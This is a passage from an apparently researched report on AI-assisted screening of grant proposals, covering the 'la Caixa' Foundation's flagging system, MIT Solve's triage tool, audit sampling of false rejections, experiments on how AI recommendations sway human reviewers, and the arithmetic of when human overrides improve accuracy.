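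In 2022 the foundation ran the system alongside its normal process without letting it affect any application, so all 546 eligible proposals went to peer review. All three models flagged 116 of them, and at least one model flagged 216. The two eligibility reviewers looked at all 216, plus 13 that no model had flagged, and they knew that some unflagged proposals were included. They rescued 30 proposals. By the paper's count, the unanimity rule and the reviewers would together have removed 86.

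The foundation could then compare these verdicts with the actual results. None of the 30 flagged proposals that the reviewers rescued had reached the interviews, but two proposals that both reviewers had discarded won funding. One of these was flagged, and the other was among the 13 that were not. Both winners looked very different from the projects that normally succeed in the programme. The peer reviewers had also disagreed about the flagged one, because some thought its impact would be too local.

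Losing one winner is a tolerable result. With a success rate of about 5%, removing 86 proposals at random would have eliminated about four winners. But the foundation only knows about the loss because the proposal went through peer review anyway.

The system went live in 2023. Of 493 proposals submitted, the models flagged 98. The eligibility reviewers confirmed the removal of 63 and kept the other 35, one of which reached the interviews but did not win. The reviewers overrode more than a third of the flags, so they were not simply approving whatever the models flagged. Proposals that only one or two models had flagged went to peer review as normal, and only one of those reached the interviews, where it also did not win. These results suggest that flagged proposals are usually weak, although it is unknown how the 63 removed proposals would have fared.

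### The reviewers' objections

After the trial run, the foundation showed the eligibility reviewers the full results at a workshop. Their most serious objection was that they could not approach a proposal neutrally once they knew that an algorithm had discarded it, and they discussed whether it would be better not to know. The foundation accepted that reviewers have an incentive to agree with the system, since they don't have to justify agreeing, but it still refused to hide which proposals the algorithm had discarded. It argued that reviewers who did not know why they had been given a proposal would have to assess it in full, so the system would save no work.

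This reply addresses the downside of hiding the flag but not the reviewers' worry. The foundation had already tried an alternative on a small scale, which was to mix unflagged proposals into the pile. If it kept doing this, reviewers could apply the same quick test to each proposal without knowing which ones the models had flagged. It could also add seeded cases, which are test cases with a known error.

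The reviewers were also concerned that the models would learn the prejudices of the fairly small group of experts who had scored proposals year after year. The foundation's study of earlier evaluations had found no evidence of systematic bias, and it was already trying to widen and rotate the group. In response to the case of the discarded winner, the foundation said that rescuing unusual proposals was the reviewers' job and that it had to make the consequences of mistakes clearer to them. Reviewers may have that duty, but the system then depends on people whose judgement the flag may have swayed. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues suggest that this incentive to agree may explain why both reviewers let the winner be discarded.

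Many reviewers doubted that the exercise was worth the trouble for so few removals, and some would have preferred a lottery among the proposals that passed the initial screening. In 2023, checking 98 flagged proposals took 196 short readings and led to 63 removals. If each removed proposal would otherwise have gone to three experts, the foundation avoided 189 full reviews. It saved time only because a short reading is much quicker than a full review. The foundation replied that any reduction in the experts' workload was useful and that larger programmes might gain more.

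### What the foundation has done since

The foundation has kept the system. According to the "la Caixa" Foundation's *Results of the Call* for 2025, it removed 76 of 714 proposals after an AI flagged them and two evaluators confirmed the flag. Its *Results of the Call* for 2026 lists 78 removals out of 800 proposals, plus one applicant who withdrew after a flag. The share removed has fallen from 13% in 2023 to 10% in 2026. Neither document includes the number of proposals that the models flagged, so outsiders can no longer work out how often the reviewers override them. In 2026, the reviewers would have kept about a third of the flagged proposals if the models flagged 120, but almost none if they flagged 80.

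The results break down applicants by gender, which allows a check that Carbonell Cortés and colleagues said the foundation should make. Over the two calls, 11.5% of proposals led by women did not pass this stage, compared with 9.0% of those led by men. If the system treated both groups alike, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so it is only a reason to keep tracking the results by gender.

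The consequences of removal have become harsher. For the 2025 call, the "la Caixa" Foundation's *Rules for Participation* ruled out any appeal but let rejected applicants try again the following year. Under the foundation's *2027 Call*, which closed on 18 November 2026, researchers could not lead a new proposal if they had led one that failed the content check in 2026, or had been principal investigators on one. The same bar applied to those whose proposals scored below 5.50 in peer review. Failing a check based on two short readings therefore has the same consequence as a poor score from at least three experts. A researcher whom the system wrongly rejects now loses two rounds. In 2024, Carbonell Cortés and colleagues called the lack of any way to contest a removal their major concern, partly because the reviewers evaluate the proposals only superficially.

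### Why false rejections stay hidden

A live system produces plenty of evidence about the weak proposals it passes and almost none about the good ones it removes. When the models pass a weak proposal, the experts give it a low score and the foundation learns of the mistake. When the models and reviewers remove a good proposal, it gets no score, interview or funding, so it produces no results to compare with those of funded projects. The applicant may suspect an error but cannot prove it. A funder that adjusts the system using the evidence it has will tend to make it stricter.

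Counting false rejections requires knowing what would otherwise have happened to the rejected proposals. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) could count them because it used past proposals on which people had already decided. A national funding programme in India had received 959 proposals, and its screening committee had sent 323 of them to peer review. The team applied two automated methods to each proposal's stated objectives. The simpler one looked for keywords that people had chosen to match the call's priorities, which favoured policy research over technology. The other used a large language model, which the paper does not name, to judge whether the objectives fitted the call's themes. The team also added fixed rules that excluded any proposal containing certain out-of-scope phrases.

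The most important measure here is recall, which is the share of the committee's 323 choices that a method also kept.

| | Keywords | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals rejected | 589 | 715 |
| False rejections (the committee had advanced them) | 68 | 175 |
| Share of rejections that were false | 12% | 24% |
| Proposals wrongly passed | 115 | 96 |
| Recall | 79% | 46% |
| Accuracy | 81% | 72% |

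The language model would have removed more than half of the proposals that the committee wanted experts to see. Its accuracy of 72% is a poor measure of this problem, because a program that rejected all 959 proposals would have agreed with the committee on 636 of them, for an accuracy of 66%. Nagarajappa and colleagues argue that funders should judge screening tools mainly on recall, because peer review cannot undo a false rejection.

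The study is weak evidence about language models in general. It covers one model and one prompt, the exclusion rules made that model stricter, and the paper reports no test of the keywords on fresh proposals. The committee may also have misjudged some proposals. A funder with a better model might get much better results, but it would have to run the same comparison to find out. The data also support the caution behind the "la Caixa" unanimity rule. If the Indian programme had removed only the proposals that both methods rejected, it would have removed 495 and lost at most 68 of the committee's choices.

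### Three-way sorting at MIT Solve

MIT Solve, which had earlier tested how AI advice affects its reviewers, began using an AI tool in 2025 to screen real applications to its Global Challenges. MIT Solve received more than 2,900 applications that year, according to its *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows*. Its *Did AI Get It Right?* explains that the tool estimated how likely each application was to pass the first round and sorted it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". Staff made the decision only for the "To Review" group.

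This focuses human effort on the applications the tool is least certain about, which is sensible if its confident verdicts are reliable. The "la Caixa" Foundation instead focuses on those where the harm to applicants would be greatest. The Zucker School of Medicine in New York sorts about 5,000 applications a year in a similar way to Solve. *AI will now read your medical school application*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges, describes the school's screeners as reading the applications that the AI system marks "yes" or "further review". It does not mention them reading applications that the system places below the baseline.

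At Solve, staff rejected most of the "To Review" applications, from 59% of those on economic prosperity to 73% of those on health. Only 3% of the group reached the semi-finals. Solve infers that it could move the thresholds and have people read fewer applications. Its figures support this, but they also illustrate how the available evidence favours stricter screening. Solve knows what happened to the "To Review" applications because staff read them. If it moves some of them into "Fail", it will no longer learn how staff would have judged them.

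Solve's staff audited 80 of the applications that the tool had passed or failed, and agreed with it on 70. The tool had passed eight applications that staff would have failed, and failed two that staff would have passed. After looking again at those two, staff decided that the tool had been right about one and wrong about the other, though they did not think the wrongly failed application would have reached the semi-finals.

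These results are encouraging, but we can't calculate a false rejection rate from them because Solve does not report how many of the 80 were fails. If half were, one error in 40 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 11%. The audit also found that when the tool and staff both failed an application, staff thought at least one of the tool's reasons was wrong in 53% of cases. A reviewer who checks a rejection by reading the tool's reasons would therefore often be relying on a faulty explanation, even when the rejection was correct.

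### How an audit sample works

An audit sample is a random set of cases that get a full, independent assessment. The fellowship programme whose tool marked 600 of its 1,000 applicants red could draw 60 of those applications at random instead of rejecting all 600 after a glance. It would remove the colours, mix the 60 in with the applications already going to full assessment, and count how many of them the assessors would advance. The draw has to be random because a sample of borderline cases would not represent the other 540.

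Suppose the assessors would advance none of the 60. This sample is too small to show that the tool makes no false rejections. If 5% of the red applications were wrongly marked, each draw would have a 95% chance of missing them, and the chance that all 60 draws missed them would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The usual convention rules out an error rate only if it would produce a sample with no errors less than 5% of the time, so the true rate could still be nearly 5%, or about 30 of the 600 applicants. As a rough rule, when a sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the true rate could be as high as 3/*n*.

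Larger samples narrow the range, but slowly. To be equally confident that fewer than six of the 600 were wrongly rejected, the programme would have to audit 235 applications and find no errors. If it audited 60 and found three false rejections, its best estimate would be 30 false rejections among the 600, with a plausible range from about 6 to more than 80. Even such a rough estimate is useful. A sample of 60 rejections by the language model in the Indian study would have contained about 15 errors on average, too many to attribute to chance.

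A programme also has to decide what counts as an error. Counting only the removed applications that would have won can be uninformative, because winners are rare. In the 2026 "la Caixa" call, only 4% of all proposals won funding. Even if the removed proposals were as good as the rest, a sample of 60 would contain no winners about 9% of the time, so finding none would prove little. About 11% of proposals reached the interviews, so under the same assumption, the chance of none in 60 doing so would be less than one in a thousand. The foundation would therefore learn much more by counting the proposals in the sample that reach the interviews, or by comparing peer-review scores.

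When the programme draws the sample also matters. If it samples proposals that both the AI system and the human reviewers have rejected, it measures the errors of the whole process. Sampling from everything the AI system flags, before anyone checks it, also shows how many of the system's errors the reviewers catch. The 2022 "la Caixa" trial was in effect an audit of the second kind that covered every flagged proposal.

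A funder can keep such an audit going and still save most of the reviewing work. The "la Caixa" Foundation removed 78 proposals in 2026 and assigns at least three experts to each proposal it evaluates, so the removals saved at least 234 reviews. Sending 15 of the 78 to peer review anyway would have required at least 45 reviews. After four years, the foundation would have a sample of 60, but because it retrains its models annually, the combined figure would describe four versions of the system. Any sampled proposal that did well in review could still compete for a grant. Technopolis Group also recommends that funders monitor false rejections (also called false negatives), but does not explain how.

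### What a second reviewer adds

Under the "la Caixa" rule, two people review each flagged proposal, and either can rescue it alone. The benefit of the second reviewer depends on how often they spot a false rejection that the first misses. Suppose each reviewer, working alone, would spot half of the false rejections. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss a given one is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, so together they catch 75%. If they always agree, together they catch only 50%.

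Most pairs fall somewhere in between. If *ρ* is the correlation between the two reviewers' verdicts on wrongly flagged proposals, the pair catches 0.75 − 0.25*ρ* of them. At a correlation of 0.5, that is 62.5%, so the second reviewer adds half as much as an independent one would.

Showing both reviewers the same flag probably raises this correlation, since it gives them the same reason to expect a weak proposal. But the flag cannot be the only cause, because one of the two winners that both "la Caixa" reviewers discarded in 2022 had no flag. The reviewers knew that most of the applications in the pile had been flagged, which may have lowered their expectations of all of them. They were also reading quickly, and they had all served on the programme's committees and knew what usually won. Two people with similar experience can overlook the same unfamiliar idea even without a flag. Carbonell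 Cortés and colleagues do not report how often the two reviewers disagreed, which would show how much the second one contributed. A funder could make the two reviewers more independent by hiding the flag from one of them, or by choosing one from outside its usual committees.

In 2022 the three models each flagged about 30% of the proposals on average. If their flags had been independent, about 15 of the 546 proposals would have been flagged by all three, but 116 were. Much of that overlap must reflect real weaknesses that all three models can detect. But all three were trained on the same past scores, and two are versions of the same base model, so they are likely to share some mistakes too. A unanimity rule filters out errors peculiar to one model, but not errors that all three make.

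### Why unusual proposals are most at risk

The errors that all three models make are likely to fall on proposals that do not resemble earlier ones. A model trained on past decisions learns which features of a text went with high scores, such as familiar methods, a conventional work plan or the vocabulary of an established field. Its training data contains few proposals that use a new method or combine distant fields, and perhaps none that succeeded. The model therefore has little basis for judging such a proposal except how it differs from past winners, and it may treat those differences as weaknesses. Technopolis Group makes the same point about innovation funding, where a breakthrough is often valuable because it differs from what came before.

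The "la Caixa" Foundation warned its eligibility reviewers that the models might flag good proposals for being too special or innovative. Yet its *Rules for Participation* for 2025 encouraged projects in emerging fields and with "unconventional approaches to health problems". An applicant who submitted such a project ran a greater risk of being flagged, and then relied on two reviewers who read quickly to recognize its merit despite the flag.

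Retraining can make the problem worse. Removed proposals never receive peer-review scores, but Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect the definition of a weak proposal to draw on earlier removals as well as low scores. If the system wrongly removes an unusual proposal one year, that proposal can become an example of poor quality the next. The error then looks like a correct decision in the data, and similar proposals become more likely to be flagged. An audit sample interrupts this cycle by supplying peer-review scores for some of the removed proposals, which can show that a removal was wrong.

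Peer reviewers can also be wary of unfamiliar work, so an audit that relies on their scores may miss some false rejections. The flagged 2022 winner had mixed reviews but got its grant after an interview. In the programme's 2020 call, proposals moved by an average of nearly four places out of twelve between the written reviews and the interviews. A funder that wants unconventional work could give a fuller review, including an interview, to the removed proposals that least resemble its past applications. It should count these separately from the random sample, because proposals chosen for being unusual can't be used to estimate how often the system errs on ordinary ones.

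## How AI recommendations change reviewers' judgements

When a reviewer agrees with an AI recommendation, the funder's records cannot show whether she would have made the same decision without it. Researchers can measure the effect of recommendations by giving the same applications to two comparable groups of reviewers, showing the recommendations to only one group, and comparing their decisions.

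### How a recommendation influences a reviewer

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, even if it is a poor guide, which psychologists call anchoring. A reviewer who would have given a proposal 5 out of 6 might see an AI score of 3 and settle on 4. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses rated their concern about past intensive-care patients from 1 to 10. In some cases they also saw an AI system's estimate, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention. Compared with working unaided, they did 53–67% better when the AI predictions were most accurate and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. The researchers concluded that the nurses were still trying but could not reliably tell when the AI was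 wrong.

A ranked or coloured list also affects which applications people read properly, as the ICO found with hiring managers. A reviewer who starts at the top has less time and energy left for the bottom, so a good application there may get no real assessment from anyone.

Once reviewers have a verdict, they may also look for less evidence against it, and some people avoid such evidence. Alex Chan of Harvard Business School asked participants to act as loan officers and assess real applications for $10,000 loans with AI advice. According to Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026), participants often chose not to see why the AI system rated one applicant riskier than another, although the explanation might have revealed that race or gender played a part. They skipped explanations more often when their bonuses depended on the loans being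 repaid.

Finally, disagreeing usually takes more work than agreeing. The "la Caixa" reviewers did not have to justify accepting a flag. A written rationale from the AI system makes agreeing easier still, because it supplies the reasons, while a reviewer who disagrees has to come up with her own. She also takes a personal risk, because her colleagues may remember if she rescues a proposal that later fails, but nobody will find out if she lets a good one be rejected.

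### The MIT Solve experiment

The most directly relevant experiment, which Lane, Boussioux and colleagues report in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, took place at MIT Solve in spring 2024. The team drew 48 applications at random from the 531 submitted to that year's Global Health Equity Challenge, and 228 people screened them, making 3,002 pass-or-fail decisions in total.

Solve screens applications against five criteria, and failing any one is enough for rejection. The researchers classed three as objective: whether the project has at least a prototype, whether it addresses the challenge, and whether it depends on technology. They classed the other two as subjective: whether the application is complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to deserve an external reviewer's time.

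Each participant worked in two of three conditions: no AI recommendation, GPT-4's verdict on each criterion, and the verdict with a written rationale of about 200 words. In every condition, participants could read the full application and apparently also an AI-generated summary, so the condition without recommendations was not entirely free of AI. They had a timer set to two and a half minutes for each application.

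The AI system was strict by design. Its prompt limited passes to applications that clearly met the criterion, and the researchers required a confidence score of 75%, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. The system recommended passing 20 of the 48 applications and rejecting 28, 11 on objective criteria and 17 on subjective ones. Solve normally removes about half of its applications at this stage.

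| | No recommendation | Verdict alone | Verdict with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications that reviewers passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Agreement with the AI system overall | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreement when it recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement when it recommended rejection on objective criteria | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Agreement when it recommended rejection on subjective criteria | 24% | 44% | 56% |

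The first column shows how often reviewers happened to agree with recommendations they had not seen. Seeing the verdict raised agreement by 19 percentage points, and adding a rationale raised it by another two. Recommendations also made reviewers 9 percentage points more likely to reject an application (6.5 points with the verdict alone and 11.5 with the rationale).

Seeing the rationale made reviewers more likely to agree with the AI system only when it rejected an application on subjective grounds. Unaided reviewers seldom agreed with these rejections, partly because they tended to give applicants the benefit of the doubt. Agreement was 44% when reviewers saw only the verdict and 56% when they also saw the rationale. The rationale therefore had the most influence where it was hardest to check. Reviewers can check in seconds whether an applicant describes a working prototype, but they have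 no such check for whether a project deserves a reviewer's time. The 12-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006), but it is based on only 17 applications to one competition.

Participants also had too little time to read everything closely. Rationales for all five criteria would come to about 1,000 words, which take most people around four minutes to read, and participants had less time than that for the whole application. They took no longer with rationales than without them, so they must have skimmed the rationales, the application or both. Reviewers with time to compare the two might have responded differently.

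#### Experts and non-experts

The 72 experts were 20 Solve staff and 52 of its judges and affiliates. They counted as experts because they knew Solve, and they did not necessarily know about health care. The other 156 participants were 113 business undergraduates at the University of Washington and 43 students and recent graduates from a leadership programme.

The AI system's rejections influenced both experts and non-experts. When it gave a rationale for a subjective rejection, experts became 27 percentage points less likely to pass the application and non-experts 34 points less likely, a difference that could be due to chance. When it gave a rationale for recommending an application, non-experts became about 16 points more likely to pass it, but experts only 3 points more likely. The experts seem to have discounted the AI system's praise more readily than its criticism.

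Experts in other fields are sometimes better than non-experts at resisting bad advice from AI. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes research on diagnosing skin cancer in which non-experts deferred to the AI system even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. A clinician can compare the AI diagnosis with what she knows about skin disease. Knowing how Solve works probably helps a reviewer much less when the AI system rates a project as weak.

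#### The mouse-tracking evidence

Software recorded participants' mouse clicks in every session except the one with Solve's staff. The researchers treated more clicks as a sign of deeper engagement. They concluded that reviewers who engaged more with the AI system's objective rejections were more likely to override them, especially when they had a rationale.

Their figures support a narrower conclusion. Among reviewers who clicked a lot, having a rationale made less difference to the decision, but mostly because unaided reviewers became much harsher the more they clicked. Reviewers with rationales did not become more likely to pass an application as they clicked more, so there is little sign that engagement led to extra overrides. Clicks also don't show what a reviewer was thinking. A reviewer who already disagreed with the AI system might have clicked around to find support for her view.

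The pattern was different for subjective rejections. Among reviewers who saw only the verdict, more clicking was associated with more rejections, compared with the unaided group. Lane and colleagues suggest that these reviewers were testing whether the AI system was right. They may equally have been looking for faults that would explain its verdict, and reviewers who look for faults are likely to find some in almost any application.

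### Whether the decisions improved

Stricter reviewers are not necessarily better at screening, so the researchers measured the quality of the applications by asking Solve judges to rate their fit with the challenge, innovativeness, feasibility and impact. Each judge rated six of the 48 applications, and the researchers averaged the scores. If screening works well, the applications that reviewers pass should have much higher ratings than those they reject.

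Without a recommendation, people rated the applications that Solve's judges considered strong 0.15 to 0.26 points higher than the weak ones, depending on the quality rated. The gap was 0.29 to 0.42 points with the AI's verdict alone and 0.27 to 0.44 with its rationale as well. Both forms of advice therefore helped people to distinguish strong applications from weak ones, by the judges' standards. The 3,002 decisions covered only 48 applications, and the analysis does not appear to adjust for this, so the evidence is weaker than it would be with 3,002 separate applications. These results also depend on what the judges liked, and a project they liked may still fail.

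The research team's account of these results has changed. The 2024 paper emphasised that AI advice made screening more rigorous, and cautioned about over-reliance. *The Future of Decision-Making*, the HBS AI Institute's summary of that paper, described the rationale condition as particularly effective because reviewers followed it more. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) used the same 3,002 decisions but treated this extra compliance as the problem. Reviewers did better with either kind of AI advice than without it, but rationales did not improve quality more than the verdict alone did. The researchers also found signs that rationales led reviewers to reject more of the unconventional applications with high potential.

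Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, said in ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that when the AI system recommended rejecting an application that experts had rated highly, reviewers who saw only the verdict overrode it 80% of the time, while those who also saw the rationale did so 40% of the time. The drop is much bigger than the average for subjective rejections, where overrides fell from 56% to 44%. But the AI system recommended rejecting only 28 applications, and presumably few of them had high ratings, so one or two unusually persuasive rationales could account for much of the difference.

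A further version compares reviewers' decisions with those of four experts. It attracted press coverage in August and September 2026, including Wright's (2026) *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, by the technology consultancy Okoone, the AI's verdict alone brought reviewers closer to the experts, but adding a rationale cancelled out the improvement. Reviewers with rationales passed fewer weak applications but made substantially more false rejections.

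This is a new analysis of the 2024 experiment, so it doesn't show how people respond to current models. It also differs from the earlier versions on whether reviewers with rationales do better than reviewers with no recommendation, probably because it measures quality differently. In every version, though, verdicts alone improved decisions and adding rationales didn't improve them further. The increase in false rejections would be the most worrying result for a funder.

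### When rationales help

Experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond Solve and GPT-4. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich and Dhooghe (2026) gave people AI predictions with explanations of varying persuasiveness. The explanations made people rely on the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and their decisions were about as accurate as those of people who saw only the prediction.

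The best evidence that explanations help comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), in which Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues tested people on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw an AI answer with an explanation got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer. They agreed more often with correct AI answers and recovered from more of the AI's errors (47.5%, compared with 27.5% without an explanation).

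The same project found the opposite pattern in another experiment. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that people caught 16.2% of the AI system's errors after reading an explanation, but 37.5% when they saw only the system's estimated chance of being right. The team first published the work as "The Persuasion Paradox". In August 2026 it changed the title and reported that the differences in catching errors were not statistically significant (p = 0.055).

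One plausible reason for the mixed results is that some explanations are easier to check than others. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument, so a careful reader can find the faulty step. Similarly, a reviewer can check the claim that a proposal has no control group by turning to the page the rationale cites. If the claim is that the team lacks vision, she can only decide whether it sounds right.

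### How bias passes from AI to reviewers

If reviewers follow both good and bad advice, they will also follow prejudiced advice. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people who screened CVs for 16 high- and low-status occupations. In each of four rounds, participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and the researchers indicated their race through names such as Gary O'Brien and details such as being treasurer of an Asian student union.

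Participants had no AI advice in the first round. In later rounds they saw recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers simulated the recommendations to control the amount of bias, which they based on their earlier study of three real AI systems. The candidates were white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, and the bias sometimes favoured white candidates and sometimes the others.

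Without AI advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. They also did so with neutral advice, so practice or fatigue probably does not explain why their choices changed when the advice was biased. Participants followed moderately biased advice, and when the bias was severe, they chose the AI system's preferred candidates about 90% of the time, making their decisions only slightly less biased than its recommendations. They followed the advice whichever group it favoured, which suggests that they did not follow it only because it let them act on their own prejudices.

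Because the candidates were equally qualified, participants could follow the AI system's advice without choosing a weaker candidate. Many might have resisted advice to choose an obviously weaker one. But real selections produce many near-ties, especially around the funding line, and a reviewer who uses the AI score to break each one could introduce a consistent bias even if each decision looks reasonable.

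The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). They made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI system that discriminated or one designed to be fair.

Gaudeul and colleagues report that professionals followed an AI system's advice in 55% of cases, whether the system was fair or discriminatory. Their frequent overrides therefore did not filter out the discriminatory system's bias. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it, because the professionals had biases of their own. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

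The 55% and 90% figures come from different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show that professionals are more independent than other people. Both results show that bias can affect reviewers' decisions whether they follow the AI system almost every time or only about half the time. A high override rate alone is therefore not evidence that an employer's staff are correcting discrimination.

People may not notice the influence either. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial by researchers linked to the AI company Anthropic, in which 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data with an AI agent and made a policy recommendation. Each of four analytical decisions had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent argued for. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards,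 more than half considered the final recommendation more their own work than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

The agent's side had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The task was also data analysis rather than selection. But the study is still relevant to funders that ask reviewers to record their own reasons for each decision, a common form of assurance. If those reasons came from the AI system, the record may look like independent judgement even to the reviewer who wrote it.

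### From experiments to real panels

None of these experiments reproduced a funding panel. Participants decided alone, and in the Solve study they worked 60 to 90 minutes for course credit or $15 to $20. Solve's usual process has two people screen each application independently and meet if they disagree. The experiments are therefore most informative about early screening, where one person often works quickly through a long list.

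Reviewers may override AI rejections about as often in live screening as in experiments. In the Solve experiment, reviewers overrode 40% of the AI system's rejections when they saw only the verdict, and 35% when they also saw a rationale. At the "la Caixa" Foundation in 2023, the rate was 36%, but either of two reviewers could keep a flagged proposal in, so each reviewer probably overrode the flags less often than that. The applications and AI systems were also different.

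Discussion could reduce automation bias if panel members form their own opinions first. A member who knows the field can explain why an unusual method is sound and change the result, which could not happen in the experiments. If everyone has seen the same AI score, however, the panel may mistake shared anchoring for independent agreement. A member who disagrees then has to argue against her colleagues and the AI's fluent rationale. None of these studies measured how much discussion corrects or reinforces errors.

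Concern for her reputation could also make a reviewer read more carefully, if she expects colleagues to question her reasoning. But it could instead lead her to agree with the AI system, because a mistake would then look less like her own. In Chan's loan experiment, participants were less curious about the AI system's reasons when their own money depended on the outcome, which suggests that higher stakes don't always make people more careful. Grant reviewers, however, rarely have a financial stake of that kind.

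An hour-long session also can't show how reviewers' behavior will change over months of use. They might learn where the AI system tends to fail, or they might stop checking it, since a reviewer who has checked 200 rejections and found nothing wrong has little reason to read the next one closely. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua studied this concern in an earlier field experiment with recruiters. The HBS AI Institute quotes his warning that workers may follow recommendations "mindlessly" if the AI appears too good. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes more recent work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that more reliable AI systems can make it harder and costlier to motivate the people who oversee them.

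## When overriding the AI improves decisions

Human review makes decisions more accurate only if reviewers correct more errors than they add. Reviewers who follow an AI system too readily let its errors through, while those who override it can replace a correct recommendation with a wrong decision.

### The arithmetic of overrides

Let *e* be the AI system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *w* the share of its correct recommendations that they wrongly reverse. Compared with following every recommendation, review improves accuracy when

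*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

Suppose the system is wrong about 10% of applications, and reviewers correct 40% of its errors but wrongly reverse 5% of its correct recommendations. In every 100 applications, they correct four of the ten errors but introduce 4.5 new ones, leaving 10.5 errors instead of 10. These reviewers are eight times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation as a right one. To reduce errors, they would have to be more than nine times as likely, because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nine to one. For yes-or-no decisions, overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are right, and in this example only 47% are.

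A better AI system makes the test harder to pass. If the error rate fell to 2% and the reviewers behaved as before, they would correct 0.8 errors per hundred applications and add 4.9. They might also pay less attention, as Dell'Acqua warned. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes an account of his experiment, according to which recruiters with a high-quality AI system made worse decisions than those with a poorer one. A review step that improves decisions can therefore start to worsen them when the AI system is upgraded.

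Automation bias lowers both *c* and *w*, because a reviewer who agrees more often corrects fewer errors and overrides fewer correct recommendations. A reviewer who approves everything has a *c* and a *w* of zero and does not affect accuracy.

### When some errors cost more than others

The formula counts every error equally, but a false rejection may waste a year of an applicant's work, while wrongly advancing a weak proposal gives the funder one needless full assessment to do. Suppose a funder judges a false rejection to be five times as bad as a needless assessment, and its reviewers check 100 proposals that the AI system would reject. With the same rates as before, they rescue four good proposals, which avoids harm equal to 20 needless assessments, and send 4.5 weak ones forward, which adds 4.5 needless assessments. Review now does much more good than harm, although it still adds more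 errors than it corrects.

The time reviewers spend on checks reduces the benefit. If each quick check takes a tenth as long as a full assessment, 100 checks take as long as ten full assessments, which leaves a net gain of 5.5. On these figures, checking is worthwhile only if a false rejection is at least 3.6 times as bad as a needless assessment.

The same people do more harm than good if they check 100 proposals that the system would advance. They save four assessments by removing weak proposals, but they also remove 4.5 good ones, a loss equivalent to 22.5 assessments. A funder with these reviewers should have them check only the proposals the system would reject, as the "la Caixa" Foundation does.

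A check that corrects nothing isn't worth doing, whatever the costs, so a funder needs some estimate of *c*. The foundation's reviewers discarded one flagged winner in 2022, which is far too little evidence for an estimate.

### Three studies of human discretion

The best-known field studies of overrides predate the use of large language models in selection and concern simpler scoring tools. But they include records of what happened afterwards, which most grant programmes lack.

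*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job similar to data entry or call-centre work. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whomever they preferred. Workers received weeks of paid training, but half of those who left did so within 99 days, so the researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about a quarter.

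The researchers then compared the 445 managers who used the test. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow or red applicant while a better-rated one went unhired. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed about 6% less time, compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants. Some green applicants whom managers passed over later got a job at the same firm. They stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them and 4% longer than the yellow ones, though the 4% difference could be due to chance.

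This study was not an experiment. Hoffman and colleagues also could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because green applicants declined. The pattern persisted in groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where that explanation is less likely. The study is good evidence that these managers overrode the test too often, though some overrides may have been right.

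In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large American city. The judges had to release most defendants before trial while limiting missed court dates and new arrests. A points-based algorithm gave the judges risk scores and recommended whom to detain. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that a lenient judge would not look unskilled just for releasing more people.

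The researchers had the same problem as a funder that wants to count false rejections, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But judges received their cases more or less at random, and some released far more people than others. The outcomes under lenient judges therefore gave some indication of how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved, and the researchers extrapolated from those outcomes.

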